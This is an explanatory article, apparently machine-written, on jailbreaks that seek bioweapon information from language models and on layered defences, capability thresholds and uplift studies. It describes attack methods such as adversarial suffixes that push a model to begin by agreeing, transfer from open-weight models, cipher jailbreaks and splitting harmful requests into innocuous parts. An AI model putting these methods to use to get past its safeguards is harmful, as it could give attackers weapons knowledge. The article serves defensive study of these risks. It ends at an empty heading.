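# Adversarial attacks on language models that seek bioweapon information, and how to defend against them

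## What the attacks are and why biology is the main worry

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to write software, study for exams and understand blood test results. Developers train the models to refuse some requests and build filters around them. A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block.

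The most serious worry is that someone could use a jailbreak to get sustained help with a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

### How a model comes to hold dangerous knowledge

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so that an answer comes out one token at a time. In symbols, the probability of a text made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ is

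P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and the largest models have trillions of them. In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over existing text and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

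Language models learn biology without anyone intending it, because training improves their ability to predict the next word, and knowing some virology helps a model predict the text of a virology paper. The same report notes that a model trained on virology papers might also give better assistance with potentially harmful tasks. Developers can try to filter the training text, but whether a document is harmful depends on the context, and much of the hazardous material also makes the model useful to medical students.

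After pre-training, the model continues whatever text it receives, including dangerous questions. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, have people rate its replies, and adjust its parameters to make highly rated replies more probable. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.

Refusal training rewards a model for refusing certain kinds of request. Nothing in that reward erases the biology, so the model may still have the knowledge after training. Jailbreaks are evidence of this. The attacker typically rewords the request without supplying any science, so if a model without a search tool answers correctly, the knowledge must already have been in its parameters. Developers rely on the same fact when they measure a model's knowledge by testing a helpful-only model, an internal version without refusals.

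### Universal jailbreaks, transfer and access to the parameters

Someone who wants one forbidden answer can keep trying until an attempt happens to work. A weapons project would take months and require answers to many questions, so defenders worry most about the universal jailbreak, which is a single reusable strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests.

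FAR.AI's researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack techniques, and worked out how much an attacker would have to spend with it to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain they tested. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for a low-effort attacker using this toolkit, and an expert could probably find far more ways to break the models.

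Attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. Some require the model's parameters, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. With them, an attacker can calculate how a change to the input would change the reply, or modify the model until it no longer refuses. Other attacks need only a chat window, where the attacker sends messages, reads the replies and tries again. This can be enough. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%.

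Keeping a model's parameters secret does not fully protect it from attacks that depend on them, because an attack built on one model can also work on another, which is called transfer. An attacker can develop an input on an open-weight model and then send it to a closed one. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed that an automated attack could transfer in this way. Secrecy still makes the attacker's work harder, to a degree that depends on how well the attack transfers.

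### Why developers put biology first

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate research and weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who saw only the laboratory questions behind either project could reasonably think they came from a person who wanted to harm people.

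Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that AI could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate. A safeguard that goes by subject matter alone will therefore block a lot of honest work. Anthropic accepted that drawback when it launched Fable 5, which blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the block, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

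Nuclear physics also involves dual-use research, so dual use does not explain why biology ranks higher. Many companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, still treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one category in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concentrates on chemical and biological weapons for now. The company argues that knowledge, which a chatbot can supply, can speed up their development much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, where access to materials is the tighter limit.

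Biological weapons are a greater worry than chemical ones because a pathogen with pandemic potential can spread from person to person without further effort by the attacker. An attacker with a chemical weapon would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and each would give the authorities a chance to step in. To illustrate the possible damage from a pandemic, Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

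Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and those attacks have caused limited casualties so far. Anthropic acknowledges this but bases its case on expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. Hypothetically, if AI raised the chance of an attack that kills ten million people by 0.1 percentage points, the expected death toll would rise by 10,000, even though the attack would probably never happen. The probability is the weakest part of this calculation because nobody knows it well.

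That probability depends partly on how much of the obstacle is knowledge, and experts disagree about this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think novices still face serious barriers to acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. But *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a recent international expert consensus that frontier models are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. Both views could be right, since misuse may require less expertise than before while materials and laboratory skill still stop most people. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices.

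### Three questions that news reports often merge

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reprints a New York Times article about scientists who tested chatbots. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026) retells a BBC report on Mindgard, a security firm that jailbroke two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Neither headline makes clear whether the model merely answered, whether its answer was correct and detailed, or whether it would have helped someone succeed in making a weapon.

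Testers can most easily measure whether the model answered. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets a reply they count as harmful. Cisco's 88% is an attack success rate. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and how strictly they judged the replies, and a confident reply full of mistakes may well count as a success.

To find out whether an answer is correct, testers need an expert or a set of questions with known answers. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) takes the second route and keeps the two measurements apart. The success rate there is the share of questions on which the jailbreak gets any reply other than a refusal. The utility is the share of those replies that are correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that the attack destroys:

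tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy.

Suppose a model without refusals gets 80% of the questions right. A jailbreak gets replies to 90% of the same questions, and 60% of those replies are correct. The attack success rate is 90%, and the jailbreak tax, which is the relative loss in accuracy, is (80 − 60) ÷ 80, or 25%.

A high jailbreak tax would help defenders, because attackers would mostly get degraded answers, but defenders cannot count on this with stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different strengths and found an average tax of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. The study used multiple-choice science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, so it measures how much ability survives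 a jailbreak and does not show that anyone obtained a usable plan.

An answer's usefulness to an attacker is measured by uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with other available tools. A correct answer is only part of what someone needs to make a biological weapon. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, looked at press coverage of alarming chatbot transcripts. In that coverage, the developers insisted that the examples do not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but outside experts also cautioned that chatbots alone do not suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

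Good test scores do not establish how much a model would help a real attacker, either. Anthropic says this is because it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge (the practical ability to turn theory into working results), and testers have to use harmless substitutes for the real tasks. In one of the company's trials, people with an unrestricted model wrote much better weapon-acquisition plans than people with only the internet, but all of them still hit critical failures.

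### The layers of defence

Every known safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several in sequence, which engineers call defence-in-depth. If an attack got past each of three layers one time in ten, and the layers failed independently, it would get past all three only one time in a thousand. Real layers are not that independent, because the same disguise may get a request past both the model and the filter that monitors it. A layer also gives no protection when it is not running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

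The main layers against biological misuse are:

- Knowledge removal: developers keep hazardous material out of the training text, or try to make the model lose what it has learned.
- Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline.
- Classifiers: separate, usually smaller AI systems that judge whether a question or an answer is dangerous, and can block it.
- Access rules, which decide who may use the strongest models and who gets looser safeguards after a check of identity and work.
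- Monitoring: staff and software look for signs of misuse, close accounts and repair the weaknesses they find.
- Controls outside the model, such as laws and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

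## Zou et al. (2023) and what it showed about refusals

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, inventing a scenario to mislead the model and revising it if the model still refused. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed that software could write jailbreaks, and that a jailbreak built on small open-weight models could also get answers from ChatGPT and other closed chatbots. They note in their project overview that handmade jailbreaks had taken a lot of effort and that developers could often patch them easily.

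Earlier attempts to automate the search had mostly failed. Software that attacks an image classifier can make a pixel very slightly brighter and measure whether the classifier gets closer to a mistake. Text can't be changed that gradually, because the software can only swap one token for another, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

A month before the Zou paper, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reported that existing text attacks had limited success against chat models. This could mean either that the models were robust or that the attacks were too weak. To find out which, the researchers used brute force to find inputs that worked, then tested whether the automated attacks could find them in the same set of possible inputs. If an attack misses an input that is known to exist, its failure is not evidence that the model is safe.

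Zou and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers also had a different goal. Most work on text attacks tried to fool classifiers, such as software that judges whether a review is positive. Such an attack succeeds only if a person would still read the altered text the same way, so researchers couldn't use gibberish. But a chatbot should refuse a harmful request whatever text surrounds it, so an attacker can add gibberish to the request.

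### What the method looked for

The method adds a string of text, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Each token depends on those before it, so once the model has begun by agreeing, it is unlikely to refuse and often goes on to answer.

The researchers used gradients to find such a suffix. Gradients measure how changes in the input would affect the probability of that opening. Computing them requires the model's parameters, so the researchers used open-weight models. They looked for a single suffix that worked on many requests, which would make it a universal jailbreak, and on several models, which made transfer to other models more likely.

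The results suggest that refusal training in 2023 mostly affected how a reply began. Once the model had started to agree, little seemed to stop it from using what it had learned. Zou and colleagues connect this to a conjecture by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that a model will always be open to attack if training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it. The experiments are consistent with the conjecture but do not prove it. Developers have since tried to train models to refuse even partway through a reply.

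### AdvBench and the attack success rates

No existing benchmark measured whether an attack could get harmful content out of a chatbot, so the authors built one, AdvBench. It has two parts:

- 500 harmful strings, which are short pieces of toxic or dangerous text, 16 tokens long on average. The attack succeeds only if the model produces the exact string.
- 500 harmful behaviours, which are instructions such as a request for help with a crime. The attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

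The strings are the harder test because they require precise control over the model's output. The new method got Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot, to produce 88% of the first 100 strings, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, the best earlier method. On Llama 2, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, the rates were 57% and 3%.

On the harmful behaviours, Zou et al.'s method improved greatly on AutoPrompt only for Llama 2, where a single suffix worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt was nearly as good, and a single suffix from either method worked on 98% of such requests.

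Zou et al. then tested suffixes built on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, against closed chatbots, using 388 harmful behaviours. The last column of the table below gives their "ensemble" figure, in which a behaviour counts as a success if at least one of several suffixes worked.

| Model | No attack | Best short suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
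| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The ensemble figures apply to an attacker patient enough to try every suffix. PaLM-2's rate is not quite comparable with the others because Zou et al. checked eight of its replies to each request and counted a success if any complied.

Zou et al. give several other figures for GPT-4 in the same paper and do not explain the differences. The introduction has "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, the overview of results has 53.6% for GPT-4, and a later summary has "over 50%". The 53.6% appears beside a figure for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) that also differs from the table, so both probably come from another run or an earlier draft. The 46.9% figure is the safest to cite because Zou et al. state exactly how they measured it.

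### Why transfer was weaker than it first looked

Zou et al. warned against taking Claude 2's low rate as a sign that newer models were becoming robust. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a kind of copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers knew from image classifiers that attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy. Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. One author then spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them through, so a low rate for the automated attack alone did not mean that a person would fail.

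Later tests support the explanation about copies. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found that suffixes did not transfer to models trained by preference optimisation, such as Llama 2 and Gemma. This method trains a model on judgments of which answer is better. Suffixes did not even transfer between the smaller and larger versions of Llama 2. The researchers concluded that their results refuted earlier claims of reliable universal transfer, but they did not rule out that some suffixes transfer.

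*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the most useful figures for newer closed models. The researchers built suffixes on a small Qwen model and tried them on seven others. The suffixes worked in more than a fifth of cases on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment tested prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so the rates for harmful questions could differ. Even so, keeping a model's parameters secret seems to protect it from suffixes built on other models better than the 2023 results suggested.

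### What counted as a success

Zou et al. (2023) noted that models differ in their ability to give, for example, correct instructions for an explosive device, so they judged only whether a model tried to comply with a request or instead refused or evaded it. They did not check whether any weapons information was accurate or useful. AdvBench covers profanity, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal suggestions, and has no separate category for biology.

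The Center for AI Safety, where Zou and Wang worked, opened its newsletter about the attack with step-by-step instructions for creating a pandemic pathogen as an example of what a user might request. But the experiments provide no evidence that a suffix could get a model to give accurate instructions of that kind.

A model can also agree to a harmful request without giving harmful information. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a test of universal suffixes on three open-weight models. With the suffixes, two Qwen models agreed to the requests but then wrote about unrelated topics, including Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their answers averaged below 0.05 on a scale where 1 is the most harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's answers were more harmful, averaging about 0.28 on requests that the researchers had not used to build the suffix.

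Researchers have since replaced phrase matching with language model judges, but these judges differ in what they count as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six automated evaluators with human labels and found that the choice of evaluator affects the results. Two attack success rates on AdvBench are therefore comparable only if the same evaluator produced both.

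### Disclosure and the first defences

Before publication, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week, without listing Meta among them. If so, the companies had at most a few days' notice. The researchers withheld some suffixes but published the full method, arguing that it was simple, that similar techniques were already public, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover it.

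The companies could block the suffixes they had seen, but the software could keep producing new ones. "There is no obvious solution," Zico Kolter, a co-author of the paper, told Metz.

The suffixes did have an obvious weakness, which is that most of them looked like gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, the logarithm of the perplexity is

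−(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

Ordinary sentences score low because each token is fairly predictable from the ones before it. The filter blocks any request that scores above a set limit. A stricter version, called a windowed filter, checks the request in short sections so that a long normal passage cannot hide a short strange one.

The basic and windowed filters both caught practically every suffix. The basic filter also wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered this too many false positives to refuse every flagged request, and suggested passing those requests to other defences instead.

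They then tested the filter against an attacker who knew about it and searched for a suffix that was both effective and natural-sounding. But as the researchers put more weight on natural text, the attack success rate fell below the rate for the same requests with no suffix. The most evasive version of the attack still got past the windowed filter 32% of the time.

An attacker can avoid this trade-off by writing readable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that when Google tested a perplexity filter on Gemini, it worked extremely well against gibberish but poorly against readable attacks. The paper also warns that code, web links and mathematics can set off the filter. DNA and protein sequences probably would too, which would make the filter particularly inconvenient for biologists.

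Jain and colleagues also tried having a second model paraphrase each request before the chatbot saw it. On Vicuna, this cut the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no adversarial suffix. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10% to 15%. The researchers got an attack through the paraphrase intact when they had access to the paraphrasing model's parameters, but they thought this would be much harder without it.

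Random changes to the input work on a similar principle. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that suffixes are fragile: changing a small share of the characters often cut the attack success rate by more than a factor of ten. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the request and randomly change some characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each reply is harmful.
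4. Return a reply that agrees with the majority.

If each changed copy gets a safe reply with probability α, the chance that at least half of them do is

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to t = N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, this comes to about 99.4%. The guarantee depends on an assumption that the attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the suffix have changed. An attacker's task is therefore to find an input for which this is untrue.

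SmoothLLM reduced the suffixes' success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, an automated attack that produces readable jailbreaks, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defence requires running the model many times for each question. In one setting, it also lowered Llama 2's score on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 70.3%.

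Robey and colleagues also attacked their own defence, and found that suffixes built specifically against it did no better than the originals. But they used the same kind of search as Zou and colleagues, and if that search is poor at finding attacks, its failure is little evidence that the defence works.

### The comparison with computer vision

Zou and colleagues took their most pessimistic argument from computer vision. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and a decade of research had not solved this. The best defences were slow, made the classifier less accurate on normal images and worked only against narrowly defined attacks, so almost nobody used them. Systems for detecting manipulated images had all failed because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. Zou and colleagues argued that if language models followed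 the same pattern, developers should consider entirely different approaches instead of trying to repair a model that can already produce harmful content.

Much of this has held up. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 newer defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' creators had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting their attacks to each defence, Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. Their attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds protective text that software has optimised to prevent harmful replies. The researchers tested each defence separately, so the results do not show how well several would work together.

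The original defence papers had mostly relied on old attacks or on generic searches that ignored the defence. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, explain why this is misleading. Let δ* be the largest change in a model's behaviour that any permitted change to its input could cause. Then

largest change an attack has found ≤ δ* ≤ limit that a mathematical proof guarantees.

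For small image classifiers, researchers can sometimes narrow the gap from both sides, using attacks to raise the lower figure and proofs to reduce the upper one. Large language models are too big, and language is too complex, for such proofs to be useful, so defenders have only the lower figure. If the attack is weak, that figure is too low and the model looks safer than it is.

The comparison with computer vision fits attackers' methods less well. In vision, simple software found better attacks than any person could. Zou and colleagues expected automated attacks on language models to overtake manual ones too, but gradient-based searches are still slow and unreliable for text. Jain and colleagues estimated that they take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such searches as close to random and note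 that the strongest jailbreaks often come from human experts. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected in 2026 came from experienced testers, and 19 of them used ciphers.

Automated attacks have since returned in a different form. The attack that broke RPO used a language model to propose readable text and learn from the results. FAR.AI's toolkit for combining known attacks is also automated. Filters for unnatural text do little against attacks like these.

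Jailbreaks may also be easier to stop than attacks on images, because a chatbot only has to avoid producing certain content, while an image classifier has to label every picture correctly. A defender can therefore check the chatbot's answer and ignore how the attacker obtained it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a classifier applied to the model's output mitigates the suffix attack. Rando and colleagues object that someone can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. This objection is especially strong in biology, because so much of the field is dual-use.

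Rando and colleagues also argued that developers had made typical attacks harder but had barely improved protection against the worst ones. FAR.AI's 2026 tests are more encouraging. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its toolkit, although an attacker who adapts to the safeguards might do better.

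## Deciding whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon

Safeguards block legitimate work as well as dangerous requests, so before building them, a developer has to decide what kind of help would be dangerous to give, and to whom. Developers usually start with a threat model, which describes a possible attacker, their goal and the obstacles they face.

### Who the attacker is and how much help they need

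Different attackers lack different things. Someone with a science degree but no laboratory experience lacks expertise, which a model might supply by explaining procedures and troubleshooting failed experiments. A state weapons programme already employs experts, and Anthropic assumes that groups like this could make known weapons without AI. Its concern is that AI could help them make new weapons that could do more damage than existing ones. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

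In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly rejects this distinction. He argues that making a known weapon much easier to produce would matter even if the group could have produced it anyway.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on people with a basic technical education. The company expects that they would need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks or months, because making a weapon is a long process. Anthropic therefore aimed mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that leave the model's abilities intact.

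Anthropic admitted that the assumption could be wrong, because someone might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out without further help. The company had no confident view of how likely this was. It left such cases out of its main analysis for the time being and accepted that its protection against them was weaker. It repeated the admission in February 2026.

Mowshowitz thinks short interactions could matter a great deal, since an attacker may be stuck at only one or two points. Which view is right probably depends on the attacker. A beginner who lacks nearly every skill would need the sustained help that Anthropic describes, but a trained biologist might need only one answer. Trained biologists are far rarer than beginners, but each would start much closer to success.

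### The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The three leading American developers each have at least one for biology. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's are in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and the current wording of Anthropic's is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

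| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining, and then using, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
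| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Making a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts, or nobody if the model does the work itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic's non-novel threshold is close to OpenAI's High threshold. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, which no test of a model can measure directly.

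Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, and its August 2026 risk report uses the new wording. In February the company had described the threat as moderately resourced attackers creating weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. To cross the threshold now, a model must be able to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing a new weapon. Anthropic's footnotes describe a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. The specialists it would otherwise need to recruit number in the hundreds.

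Under the new wording, the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19, which is a lower threshold than before. But the wording also narrows the kind of help that counts, and Mowshowitz worries about looking only at that kind. For example, a model that made ten competent scientists much faster might be dangerous without replacing any specialist.

Developers also have to say what they are comparing the model with. Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, and OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps developers from missing growth in the total amount of help when each new model adds little to the one before it. But it also makes the thresholds hard to test, because participants in a trial use today's internet, which contains much more than it did in 2021.

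### Which models count as having crossed them

Developers apply stronger protections without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below the threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer make that argument for Claude Opus 4, so it applied a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It then extended ASL-3 to every model with similar or greater general abilities.

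By August 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, as though they had crossed the threshold for non-novel weapons, according to an article on the investment site Webull. The company judged that neither model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons. It considered the uplift from the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 limited, with some uncertainty.

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI classed as High in biology. OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice enough to meet the High threshold. GPT-5 received the same classification a month later. In 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI rates each field separately, so that rating does not apply to biology.

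Google DeepMind announced in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early warning level, which the company sets below the threshold to allow time to prepare. In November 2025 it concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not crossed the threshold.

### What knowledge tests can and cannot show

The easiest way to gather evidence is to give the model an exam. The best-known exam in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and other researchers published in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, are about practical problems in virology laboratories. The researchers tried to cover knowledge that people usually learn through lab work and that is hard to find online.

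Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test in 2025, and Anthropic reported 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The experts scored low because the questions are hard. They can still run laboratory experiments, which the higher-scoring models cannot physically do.

The test no longer separates dangerous models from safer ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic never placed under its stronger protections, scored 39.7%, so Anthropic now uses the test only to track the trend. Harder tests still distinguish between models to some extent. In one, the model must complete a long virology task from start to finish, and Anthropic takes a score of 0.8 as a sign that a model may need ASL-3 protections. Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and the older Sonnet 4 scored 0.64.

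To assess whether models could help design novel weapons, Anthropic has asked them to design harmless biological agents. Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on these questions, while people with PhDs scored 0.14. Anthropic calls the test a weak signal because nobody knows what score would correspond to a real ability to design a weapon.

### Studies of planning

A planning study tests whether people with a model write better plans than people without one. The first large studies, published in 2024, found little difference. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked teams of three to plan a biological attack. Some teams could use a chatbot as well as the internet. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts then judged whether each plan was viable. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference to the plans' viability.

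OpenAI's study in the same year had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25 on a ten-point scale, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies are now outdated because they tested models that are several generations old.

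Anthropic's later trial found a much larger effect. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had a version of Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, which is 2.53 times the internet-only score. Anthropic had set its threshold for stronger protections at 2.8 times, but it applied them to Opus 4 anyway.

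Every plan still contained critical failures, and one might be enough to stop a real project, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a plan is 63% of the way to a working weapon. The scores were also quite uncertain, by plus or minus 13 percentage points for the Opus 4 group.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested written protocols in a laboratory to see whether they would work, which is better evidence than a marking scheme. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with the internet alone. But the non-experts' task was to write protocols, which is a different skill from carrying them out.

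### Trials in the laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from trials in which beginners do the laboratory work themselves. In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Its researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. Over the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together imitate a difficult virology procedure.

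Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the whole procedure, compared with five of the 76 people without them. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without models. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have increased success considerably or reduced it slightly.

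A trial in which so few people finish can easily miss a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the number of people who completed the procedure, from five to ten, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Still, a rough calculation from the counts puts the true completion rate with models between 9 percentage points lower and 6 points higher than without them, so a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025 is unlikely.

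Anthropic's August 2026 report cites an uplift of 1.42 from a study of 2025 models, probably this one. Mowshowitz is not very worried by a figure of that size, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He is more concerned about AI enabling people to do things they could not otherwise do at all. The trial is fairly reassuring on that question, since almost nobody in either group finished.

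Another study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that models helped far more with work done at a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Together, the studies suggest that models in 2025 helped beginners much more with answers and written plans than with physical results.

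The AI Security Institute is more pessimistic about the danger. It reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that models were significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. But Transformer's article gives no success rate for people without a model, so it is unclear how many of these novices would have succeeded anyway.

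### How developers judge their newest models

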